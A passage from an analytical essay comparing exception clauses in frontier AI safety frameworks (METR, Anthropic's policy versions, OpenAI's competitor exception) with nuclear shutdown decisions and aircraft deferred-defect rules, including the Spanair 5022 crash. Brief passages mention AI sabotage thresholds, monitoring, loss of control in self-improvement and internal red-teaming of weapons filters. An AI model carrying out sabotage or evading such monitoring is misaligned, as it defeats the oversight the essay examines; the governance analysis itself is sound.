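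The February date meant that the inspection happened six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy wanted. The corrosion had probably been developing for years, so the delay from December to February accounts for little of the damage, but it exposed the public to seven more weeks of operation with a badly weakened vessel. NRC staff later estimated that the plant's problems had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over the year before the shutdown, about 6,000 times the guideline for a small increase. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the plant's owner, the industry and the agency had failed to act properly on earlier warnings about leaks and boric acid.

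In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General reported that the agency had made its decision largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The report also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before ordering a shutdown, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed these conclusions. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance on whether to shut the plant down. It also found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the levels the agency generally accepted.

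The NRC also relied on false information. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency about the condition of the lid and past inspections. The company had supplied much of the evidence that the delay was safe. NRC staff could have tested that evidence by insisting on a direct inspection of the lid, but FirstEnergy was asking to postpone that inspection.

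## Dispatching aircraft with deferred defects

An airliner may legally carry passengers with some of its equipment broken. As with repair times at nuclear plants, the regulator approves the conditions for flying and the repair deadline before anything fails. Unlike a reactor crew, which can shut down when a second fault appears, a flight crew has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so the rules concentrate on the decision before take-off.

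An aircraft is airworthy only if it matches its approved design, so everything installed has to work. Section 91.213 of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits take-off with broken equipment unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list, and section 121.628 sets the same condition for airlines. The list names the equipment that may be out of service for a limited time and sets the terms. Legally, it counts as an approved change to the aircraft's design, so an airline that follows it is complying with the rules.

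### The master list and the airline's list

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), the manufacturer first proposes a master minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft. A board of FAA specialists develops the proposal, and the agency approves the result. Each airline then writes its own list to suit its aircraft and routes. That list may be stricter than the master list but not less strict, and the FAA must approve it and every later change.

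The European rule, in *ORO.MLR.100 Operations manual* from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), has the same two levels. The UK CAA's *ARO.OPS.205 Minimum equipment list approval* requires the regulator to assess each item on an airline's list before approving the list.

Any equipment that affects airworthiness and is not on the minimum equipment list must work. If the drafters forget an item, the aircraft stays on the ground when that item fails. An AI safety framework usually has the opposite default, because a developer that leaves out a safeguard has not promised to provide it.

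### From discovery to deadline

Every item on the list has a repair category. The day of discovery does not count towards the deadline. The right-hand column shows when repairs are due if a mechanic records the fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January.

| Category | Time allowed | Repair due by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | Depends on the item |
| B | 3 calendar days | 29 January |
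| C | 10 calendar days | 5 February |
| D | 120 calendar days | 26 May (25 May in a leap year) |

Suppose the heater that keeps ice off the outside air temperature probe has failed. The mechanic writes the fault in the aircraft's logbook and looks up the heater on the airline's list. It is in category C, and the aircraft may fly with the fault only if no icing is forecast on the route.

An M beside an item means that someone must carry out a maintenance procedure before the flight, such as disconnecting the broken part. An O means that the crew or flight planners must follow an operating procedure, such as staying below a certain altitude. These procedures serve as compensating controls, and the regulator can examine them before approving the list. The mechanic also puts a placard on the relevant switch or display so that the next crew knows about the fault.

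The captain can still refuse an aircraft whose defects the list allows. Under the EU rule in force in 2008, the captain "shall decide whether or not to accept" such an aircraft, according to *Report A-032/2008* (2011) by CIAIAC, Spain's air accident investigation commission. A captain works for the airline and feels pressure to keep to its schedule, but will also be on board. Executives who approve a substitute for a missing AI safeguard have no such personal stake in the decision.

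For the next ten days, the aircraft can fly only where no icing is forecast. If the heater still does not work at midnight on 5 February, the aircraft is grounded. This deadline is much stronger than the completion dates in federal computer-security plans, which agencies could miss while their systems kept running.

An airline that cannot get the part in time may be able to extend the deadline once, by no more than the original interval, here until the end of 15 February. In the United States, an airline with the right authorization can approve this extension itself for categories B and C, but should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension, or any extension for categories A and D, needs the FAA's agreement. The FAA can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it.

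The EASA rule also covers category D, but allows an extension only when events beyond the airline's control, such as a parts shortage, have prevented the repair. The airline normally has a month to notify the authority and must explain why it missed the first deadline. Requiring this justification is better than relying on the FAA's shorter notice period alone, because it stops airlines from treating the extension as ordinary repair time.

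American airlines must also run a programme for managing deferrals. Supervisors review how many deferrals each aircraft has, why each repair is late and when it should be finished, and the airline has to plan for the parts and staff the repairs will need.

### How equipment gets on the list

The FAA developed the idea of dispatching aircraft with deferred defects after concluding that an aircraft could maintain the level of safety in its approved design even with some equipment not working. Airlines adopted the idea in 1953. Landing lights, for example, are unnecessary on a daytime flight, and some other equipment has a backup.

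Anyone who wants to add an item to the master list must explain what the equipment does, what takes over its function when it fails, and how its loss would affect the crew's workload and any emergency procedure. The proposal must also identify the "next most critical failure", which is the further fault that would do the most harm while the aircraft flies without the item.

Suppose an aircraft has three identical pumps and can fly safely on any one of them. If one is broken at departure and another fails in the air, the third is enough, so the pump is a good candidate for the list. An aircraft with only two pumps would have none left after the second failure. The regulator might refuse to list the pump, or limit flights to conditions in which the crew could manage without it.

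A repair deadline matters even when each flight is acceptably safe, because risk adds up over many flights. If the chance of a serious second failure is 1 in 100,000 per flight, the risk for an aircraft making six flights a day is about 6 in 10,000 over ten days and about 70 in 10,000 over 120 days. Aviation regulators therefore require an expiry date as well as an acceptable level of safety, whereas Anthropic's section 6.2 does not require one.

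An airline that never uses a device might want to leave it broken permanently. EASA considers this outside the purpose of the minimum equipment list, which allows temporary exceptions to the aircraft's design, and expects the airline to get approval to modify the aircraft instead.

### Several deferrals on one aircraft

The analysis for each item usually assumes that the rest of the aircraft works. Two deferrals can therefore be unsafe together even though the list allows each alone, most obviously when one item is the backup for the other.

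Drafters can rule out combinations of defects they foresee. For instance, an airliner in the MD-80 family may fly without the light that warns that the parking brake is set only if its anti-skid brakes and take-off warning system work. But a list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can write a condition for each.

Two faults may also combine through the crew's workload, even if neither system depends on the other. Suppose one deferral means the pilots must control cabin pressure by hand, and another means they must fly without an autopilot. A crew could cope with either fault alone, but in bad weather, handling both might leave the pilots too little attention for anything else.

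EASA expects each airline's list to include guidance on multiple faults. The FAA tells airline staff to be aware of how deferrals interact and to consider what else might fail during the flight. These instructions are sensible, but they leave much of the judgement to people preparing a flight under time pressure. An AI developer could also overlook how its exceptions interact. It might approve delaying a misuse filter because account monitoring would catch abuse, then approve delaying the monitoring because the filter would block abuse.

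### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, the crew of Spanair flight 5022 reached the runway at Madrid for a flight to Gran Canaria and noticed that the aircraft's air temperature probe was overheating, with a reading that reached 104°C. The probe's heater should come on only in flight, but it was running on the ground. The crew taxied their MD-82 back to a parking stand. Spanair had a spare aircraft ready and authorized its use, but the captain did not take it.

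Two mechanics confirmed the fault and consulted the minimum equipment list. Item 30.8 allowed the aircraft to fly without the heater if no icing was forecast. The mechanics pulled the heater's circuit breaker, put an "inoperative" label on the temperature display and logged a category C deferral, which gave Spanair until the end of 30 August to repair the heater. The captain accepted the aircraft.

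The crew then taxied out with the flaps and slats retracted. These surfaces extend from the wings to give extra lift at low speed. The flaps had been set for take-off during the first taxi, but this time the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi just as they reached the flap item on a checklist, and they skipped that item. Their later checks did not catch the omission.

The take-off warning system should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but it did not. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the ground, rose no higher than about 40 feet and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. CIAIAC concluded that the crew had failed to use the checklists properly and lost control because the flaps and slats were retracted. It listed the warning system's failure to sound as a contributing factor.

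### The search for a common cause

The heater and the warning system shared a relay, an electrical switch called R2-5. On the ground, the relay was supposed to turn the heater off and the warning system on. If it had wrongly signalled that the aircraft was flying, that could explain both faults.

The investigators recovered the relay from the wreckage and found that two of its heater contacts had fused together and later separated. This could explain why the heater came on intermittently. It would not explain why the warning did not sound, because when investigators clamped one set of contacts together in tests, the other sets kept working.

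A failure of the relay's coil or power supply could have affected both systems, but the coil passed when investigators tested it, and other equipment on the same supply had worked normally before the crash. Fire had destroyed much of the aircraft's wiring, and the impact had damaged the throttle controls too badly for anyone to examine their switches. CIAIAC therefore could not establish why the warning failed, or whether the two faults were connected.

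Records from other aircraft show that the relay often caused the heater problem. According to CIAIAC's analysis, the relay caused 72 of the 90 relevant cases reported to Boeing, although its list of findings gives 71 of 103. Neither figure shows how often the warning system failed at the same time. In a test on a similar aircraft, cutting power to the relay silenced the warning, and the only sign of trouble was a high probe temperature. The Spanair crew and mechanics had no practical way to tell from that reading whether only a heater control had failed or the warning had failed too.

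Tests confirmed that pulling the heater's breaker for the deferral had no effect on the warning system. But it did cut power to a panel that supplied information to the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. The mechanics did not tell the pilots this, and item 30.8 did not mention it. CIAIAC found that the first officer was preoccupied with whether the autothrottle would work, at the expense of other duties. This is better evidence than the relay of a link between the deferral and the crash, because the cockpit recorder captured the first officer raising the subject repeatedly.

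COPAC, Spain's professional association of commercial pilots, argued in its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that parts of the official report encouraged a mistaken reading of its conclusions, and that the report did not fulfil the purpose of an accident investigation.

### Whether the list applied at all

Experts disagreed about whether the mechanics should have used item 30.8. The FAA, Boeing and Spain's aviation safety agency held that a heater running at the wrong time was still working, because its function was to heat. CIAIAC thought it could count as inoperative because it was meant to heat only in flight, and some EASA experts agreed.

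The authorities also disagreed about whether mechanics should find the cause of a fault before deferring it. The Spanish agency thought they should, while EASA saw no clear benefit. European rules did not require them to, although Spanair's own manual told mechanics to try a repair first. The accident gives some support to the Spanish view. Pulling the breaker stopped the heating without showing why the heater had come on, and the high temperature was the only visible clue that the relay might have failed. But replacing the relay might not have restored the warning, which could have failed for a separate reason.

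Flight data showed that the probe had overheated on the ground five times over the previous two days, but crews had logged only two of these episodes. Mechanics could not reproduce the fault either time. In Barcelona, the mechanic closed the entry after satisfactory tests, so no time limit for repair began. Spanair's database showed that replacing the relay had solved the same problem in May 2008, but neither of the mechanics who handled the logged faults checked the database.

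Poor records made such patterns harder to spot. CIAIAC reviewed six months of this aircraft's maintenance entries and found that 76 percent neither cited the relevant maintenance instructions nor explained how staff had applied their own knowledge. Spanair's internal audits had missed the problem. An outside audit in 2009 found a related problem, and the airline changed its manual, but later entries still did not cite the instructions.

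### Checking what must still work

The take-off warning system was not on the minimum equipment list, so the aircraft could not legally depart without it. But the system could fail without alerting the crew, and Spanair required a test only before the first flight of the day. None of the recorded overheating episodes happened on a first flight. If an intermittent relay fault was affecting both systems, the daily test could have missed it.

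After an MD-82 crashed in Detroit in 1987 without its take-off warning sounding, the manufacturer recommended testing the warning system before every flight. In October 2008, EASA made this test compulsory for European operators of the MD-82 and related models. The FAA issued only a recommendation, and later told CIAIAC that the manufacturer's manuals already covered the test. CIAIAC considered that reply unsatisfactory. It also asked the FAA to add a test of the warning system to item 30.8, so that anyone deferring a heater repair would have to confirm that the warning still worked.

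## Exceptions for emergencies and for reckless competitors

A developer that uses interim measures is late with its own safeguards but still aims for the protection it promised. Emergency and competitor exceptions instead let a developer accept more risk because of something outside the company, such as a rival's model that lacks safeguards. These exceptions have no natural end, because they don't depend on the developer finishing a late safeguard.

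A developer might justify loosening its rules by arguing that its model would help defend people against the outside threat, or that its own safeguards no longer achieve much because the danger already exists elsewhere. The second argument is usually easier to make, since the developer needs evidence only that the model would add little harm, rather than that it would help. Between 2023 and 2025, developers came to rely mostly on this second argument.

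### From extreme emergencies to ordinary rivals

In its 2023 proposal, METR worried that safety frameworks could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a developer might continue scaling if it believed the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

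A developer using the exception would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was "no longer safe". METR wanted developers to admit that the catastrophic risks were immediate and that their own systems contributed to them, but it did not ask them to tell the public. Still, few chief executives would want to send a government that message, so the requirement should discourage casual use of the exception.

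Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, published the same month, had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could then envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments and while making its case publicly as far as possible. The company would be responding to imminent harm, like a reactor crew departing from its licence under section 50.54(x), so a competitor's poor filters would not justify using the exception.

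Anthropic took the opposite position on ordinary competition in version 1.0, measuring a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. A model's safety level could later be lowered if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but other companies' language models did not count as a reason to lower it. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that catastrophic risk from other models would not make such risk acceptable from its own.

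Karnofsky made a case for escape clauses in the Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024, which also presented voluntary commitments as a way to test rules that regulators might later enforce. A competitor exception is easiest to defend as a temporary measure while commitments are voluntary, because a company that delays its own model cannot make its rivals do the same. A regulator can hold every company in its jurisdiction to the same rule.

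A month later, Anthropic reversed its position on rivals in version 2.0. In a passage that became footnote 17 of version 2.2, it wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

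The new exception was much broader than the emergency exception in version 1.0. The other developer no longer had to be a clearly bad actor, catastrophe did not have to be imminent, and Anthropic's model did not have to help anyone defend against it. Anthropic justified the exception on the grounds that it would add only a little risk itself, but it assumed this as part of the scenario and did not commit to measuring the increase.

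The approval procedure was stricter than for interim measures, which two executives could approve by themselves. Footnote 17 was part of the rule on policy changes, so the Board had to approve any reduction after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new policy before it took effect. It makes sense to require more for a decision that gives up protection, but Anthropic set no limit on how much protection the Board could give up.

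In 2025, Meta made the comparison with rivals part of its threshold through the "uniquely enable" test described earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic measured help with biological weapons against what was available in 2021 and 2023 respectively, so a rival's newer model could not make theirs look less dangerous. Under Meta's test, the baseline can move whenever a competitor releases something. Meta would then not have to announce an exception, because its model would not have crossed the threshold.

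In April 2025, OpenAI added the most detailed competitor exception of the period to its Preparedness Framework. The table compares it with the earlier texts.

| Text | Trigger | Disclosure | Minimum protection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's advice (2023) | Unacceptable risk from others' scaling, with other remedies exhausted | Tell staff, board and authorities that its own scaling is unsafe | None stated | The developer |
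| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing catastrophe | Make the case publicly as far as possible | None stated | Anthropic, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, footnote 17 (version 2.2) | Another developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own | None stated | Board, after consulting the Trust |
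| OpenAI (2025) | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Publicly acknowledge the adjustment | More protective than the other developer | Not named |

None of these exceptions expires. OpenAI has not promised to restore its own safeguards if the reckless rival withdraws its model or installs good filters.

### What OpenAI would have to show

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards only in the capability area where a rival is reckless, so a competitor's lack of biology safeguards would not justify weaker cyber safeguards. According to its announcement, the company must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and remain more protective than the rival.

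To confirm the change, OpenAI needs evidence that the rival's model has the dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards. That evidence is easiest to get when the rival has published the weights. OpenAI could download the model, undo its refusal training and run its own tests, knowing that anyone else could do the same.

A model available only through an online service is much harder to assess. Its refusals may hide what it can do. A red team can test whether dangerous answers get through, but it can't find out how well the company protects the weights or whether its staff would notice a real attacker and close the account within an hour. The announcement refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. For an unreleased model, OpenAI would have to rely on leaks, government intelligence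 or the rival's own reports.

When OpenAI is unsure whether a rival's model has crossed a threshold, it should also assume that the model has not. It does the opposite with its own model, treating any one test as a lower bound on what the model can do, so doubt leads to more protection. If it treated a competitor's model the same way, it would too readily conclude that the competitor had crossed the threshold, and doubt would lead to less protection. Rigorous confirmation should therefore mean keeping the safeguards in place until the evidence is clear.

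The exception does not name anyone to judge this evidence, so under OpenAI's usual procedure its leadership would decide. A government testing institute would be a better judge of whether the rival had crossed the threshold, because it has no product to release and might have access to both companies' models.

Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, but OpenAI does not say when it would make the announcement, whether it would name the rival, or how precisely it would describe the weaker safeguards. Naming the rival would be useful because it would pressure that company to improve and let others dispute the accusation.

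METR's proposal also requires a developer to admit in its announcement that its scaling is unsafe. OpenAI has to conclude that its adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk, so it could meet its condition with a reassuring statement. METR's version describes such an exception more honestly and would be harder for a company to use for commercial convenience.

OpenAI's promise to remain "more protective" than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 90 percent. OpenAI could lower its rate to 92 percent and still be more protective, but eight times as many dangerous requests would get through.

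A better filter doesn't necessarily make a safer product either. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each receive 100 dangerous requests. OpenAI's filter lets 8 through and the rival's lets 10 through, but an answer from OpenAI's more capable model is twice as likely to lead to a successful attack. OpenAI's 8 answers would then lead to about as many successful attacks as 16 from the rival. The number of users also matters, because a product with more users is likely to receive more dangerous requests. OpenAI should therefore compare the risk that remains after filtering, which is harder than comparing the filters.

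Two companies' safeguards may also differ in kind. If the rival has excellent security but no misuse filters, OpenAI could call itself more protective because it has some filters, even if its security is worse. Each company might then claim that the other is reckless. To prevent this, the exception could require OpenAI to match the rival on every type of safeguard and exceed it on at least one, with an outside body checking the comparison.

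OpenAI promises to share information that validates its claim, but does not say with whom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company's normal standard as vague. That vagueness would also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much protection OpenAI had given up.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's remaining condition, that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, depends on an argument about marginal risk. It has four premises:

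1. A rival has made a dangerous capability available without adequate safeguards.
2. People who want to misuse that capability can use the rival's model instead of the careful developer's.
3. The careful developer's strict safeguards therefore prevent few attacks.
4. Those safeguards have real costs, such as refusing legitimate researchers, delaying useful products or losing customers to the reckless rival.

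If all four are true, the careful developer can relax its safeguards with little extra harm and some benefit. For example, a vaccine laboratory could get help from the careful developer instead of the reckless one.

The argument depends most on the second premise, that attackers can easily substitute one model for another. This is plausible when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody can recall the copies. It is much less plausible when the careful developer's model is better at the dangerous task, or when the rival might soon fix its filters. Attackers might also use both models, turning to one for problems the other can't solve.

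The substitution argument also applies mainly to misuse. A terrorist may need only one capable model, so a second may add little risk. But a model that might act harmfully on its own adds danger even if a rival has already lost control of its own system. OpenAI nevertheless applies the exception to all three of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where one of its main concerns is keeping control of the system.

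Even where attackers can switch models, a small proportional increase in a large risk can add substantial expected harm. If a reckless rival has created a 1 percent annual chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people, raising that chance to 1.1 percent adds five expected deaths a year. OpenAI does not say whether it would consider an increase of that size "meaningful", or whether it would judge the increase relative to the existing risk or by the expected harm.

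### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to the argument is that several developers can use it at once. Suppose one reckless developer creates a 1 percent annual chance of severe harm, and four others each decide that relaxing their safeguards would add only 0.2 percentage points. Each addition is small compared with the original risk, but together they add 0.8 points and bring the total to about 1.8 percent.

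The additions can look even smaller if the developers act one after another and each includes the earlier ones in its baseline:

| Developer | Risk before it acts | Risk it adds | Increase it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Third | 1.4 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Fourth | 1.6 | 0.2 | 13% |

The fourth developer does the same amount of harm as the first but has a better excuse. The other developers could have kept the total at 1 point by keeping their original safeguards. Instead, they have nearly doubled it without any of them appearing to make a large change.

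OpenAI's requirement to be more protective than the rival does not prevent this. All four developers in the example add much less risk than the reckless one, and all might have better filters. The requirement stops a company from becoming the worst in the industry, but the whole industry can still move towards the worst company's level.

The NRC can limit the combined risk from a nuclear plant's equipment outages because it oversees the whole plant. No one has the same authority over competing AI developers, and a company deciding alone may not know what exceptions the others are considering.

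Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that the example assumes its conclusion. If attackers can substitute one model for another perfectly, the four careful developers add almost no risk, even together. This reply is sound, but it makes the case for an exception depend on an estimate of how attackers choose between models. A developer should have to publish that estimate before relaxing its safeguards. It should also calculate what would happen if every comparable developer relaxed its safeguards too, and measure the increase in risk from a fixed baseline so that earlier exceptions do not make later ones look smaller.

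### Objections and replies

OpenAI's exception drew criticism immediately. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them the company was signalling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

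Tegmark's statement concerned the wider race to build systems more capable than humans and did not address OpenAI's conditions. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The exception does cover Critical models, but it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI keep some of its own. Still, the critics are right that the incentive is toward less caution, because the exception can let OpenAI relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless.

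Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a more systematic criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what actions an object makes possible and for whom. They classified passages of the framework by whether each one demanded, requested, encouraged, discouraged, allowed or refused particular actions by OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its Board committee. They concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so, and that it demands no safety measures.

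Their best point about the exception is that OpenAI treats competition only as a reason to accept more risk. A reckless rival could also be a reason for more caution. For instance, if the rival's model leads more people to attempt biological attacks, other developers might need better monitoring to catch those who come to them for help with the steps that model gets wrong. OpenAI's framework has no provision for raising safeguards when a competitor lowers the industry's standard.

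Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot demand anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could guarantee a safety measure, however strict its wording, so their broader conclusion is less informative than it sounds. They also classify the exception as encouraging greater tolerance, but its wording, "could adjust" followed by a list of conditions, seems closer to allowing it.

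Some of their evidence about oversight was also out of date. They wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the Board's Safety and Security Committee, citing the 2024 announcement of its creation, but Altman left the committee in September of that year. Their concern about unilateral decisions still has a basis in the text, because leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. The Board can reverse such a decision but does not have to approve it in advance.

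The worry about competition extends beyond OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks and found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could weaken standards across companies over time, but did not show that it had already happened.

METR anticipated part of this criticism in 2023. It argued that developers with a flexible policy would still have to test rigorously for dangerous capabilities, and would have reason to work on safeguards early to avoid having to announce that they were proceeding with dangerous AI. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as a first step towards stricter rules for everyone.

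METR's reply is a good answer to the objection that any exception makes a framework worthless. A company under severe competitive pressure might abandon a rule with no exceptions, whereas conditions written in advance at least give staff and governments something to hold the company to. The reply is less effective against the concern that several developers will use the exception. Five developers could each truthfully admit that their scaling was unsafe, campaign for regulation and keep scaling. If governments did not act, their honesty would not reduce the danger.

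### Whether a developer has used such an exception

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly invoked its competitor exception. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework has no such exception and does not mention any use of the one in the Preparedness Framework, which remained in force. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 based on a finding that the model's safeguards were sufficient.

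Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 instead of lowering them under footnote 17 of its policy. It narrowed the security standard that month without citing a rival's behaviour. In 2026, it replaced the policy with one under which it considers marginal risk when approving models, and by July the policy had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

This record is only weak evidence that developers have resisted competitive pressure, because they can respond to it in less conspicuous ways. In its ordinary reviews, OpenAI can already give weight to rivals' models without announcing it. Those reviews draw on "any public evidence" of the rivals' safeguards, which is a lower standard than rigorous confirmation. A developer can also amend its framework. Stricter conditions on a formal exception make these alternatives more attractive, unless the developer has to disclose them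 too.

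## Anthropic's 2026 change from a pause rule to risk reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire policy, including section 6.2 on interim measures. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic no longer has to stop training or withdraw a model when a safeguard is late, so it has little need for an exception. Instead, it publishes an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those risks.

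### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It aims to promote the industry-wide recommendations by example and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
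|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new types of such weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with the fourth of RAND's five security levels |
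| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, better red-teaming and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

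Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and sabotage. It does not predict this for new weapons, and says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research. Its plan therefore falls furthest short of its recommendations for some of the most dangerous models.

Suppose a model could help an expert team design a new pathogen, and the recommended security will not be ready for a year. Anthropic could train, store and sell the model in the meantime if it judged that the benefits justified the risk. It would not need to show that its existing security gave the same assurance as the recommended security.

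Anthropic's plan for known weapons is firmer. It promises filters at least as robust as its first ASL-3 filters, along with access controls, bug bounties and security measures, but does not say it will withdraw a model if these protections fail.

To keep up the pressure that deadlines once provided, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of what it calls public goals, not hard commitments, and reports whether it meets them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for getting past its weapons filters that would match or beat the combined findings of its bug-bounty participants. This is some evidence that setting achievable goals gets work done. However, a company that misses such a goal only has to admit it, whereas under section 6.2 it could have lost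 a model.

### The collective action problem

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem, in which pausing would be good if every developer did it but could backfire for one that did it alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. This extends the marginal-risk argument from individual safeguards to the pause itself.

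If one careful company pauses alone, the world becomes safer only if the company's models were adding more risk than its research was removing from its rivals' models. Suppose the rivals would create a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe without that research, and the company's own models add 0.2 percentage points. If its research lowers the rivals' share by 0.3 points, the total is 0.9 percent while it operates, and pausing would raise it to 1 percent. If the research lowers their share by only 0.1 points, the total is 1.1 percent, and pausing would reduce it to 1 percent. Nobody has measured this effect, and the company has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

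Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, which footnote 17 of the old policy had also covered, "has not yet arisen". The bigger change was to the default. Anthropic previously had to meet its safeguard standard unless it could point to a reckless competitor, but it may now proceed unless one of a few narrow commitments to delay applies.

### How Anthropic decides to proceed

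Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report covering all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. For each threat, they describe the models' capabilities, the protections in place and the residual risk. They then give an overall assessment, determine whether the benefits justify the risks, and explain why.

After internal reviewers comment, the report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or deployment that depends on it. They then share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

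The same two people previously approved interim measures under section 6.2, but only if the measures gave the same assurance as the required safeguards. They now weigh risks against benefits, and no level of risk requires them to stop. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, tell plant owners in advance how much added risk they will normally accept.

The executives may also make important decisions between reports. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but not a full Risk Report. For a riskier model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the added risk is significant. The next Risk Report may therefore review some of these decisions only after they have been made.

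The closest thing to an exception clause is now a short passage about departures from the protections described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must either keep those protections as described or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in its next report. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but the passage sets no such aim for temporary ones. Anthropic could therefore leave a filter off for two months without substituting another safeguard, getting approval or setting an end date, as long as it later disclosed the deviation.

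### When marginal risk plays a major role

Anthropic has stricter rules for a decision to proceed because rivals are already creating similar dangers. If it judges that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must add four analyses:

- how its current and future models and protections compare with those of competitors;
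- how much that comparison affected the assessment;
- what benefits would come from keeping its models or building better ones, including for safety research and policy;
- what it has done to warn the public, encourage regulation and engage other developers.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust a veto, whereas footnote 17 only required the Board to consult it. The veto is valuable because the trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, as the company explained when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust (Anthropic, 2026).

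Anthropic could avoid this requirement in two ways. It could say that marginal risk played some part but not a major one, which would require the four analyses but not the two approvals. It could also accept a high risk because of the benefits alone, without mentioning competitors. The two executives could then approve the report themselves, even though the danger might be just as great. A rule based on the size of the risk, whatever the reason for accepting it, would close both gaps.

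The policy requires more candour than OpenAI's competitor exception. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it thinks they add little to the danger from other companies' models. OpenAI's exception requires the company to acknowledge only that it has adjusted its safeguards.

### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. In February, a highly capable model meant one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. A model that could help design a new biological weapon would not require an external review unless it also met this test.

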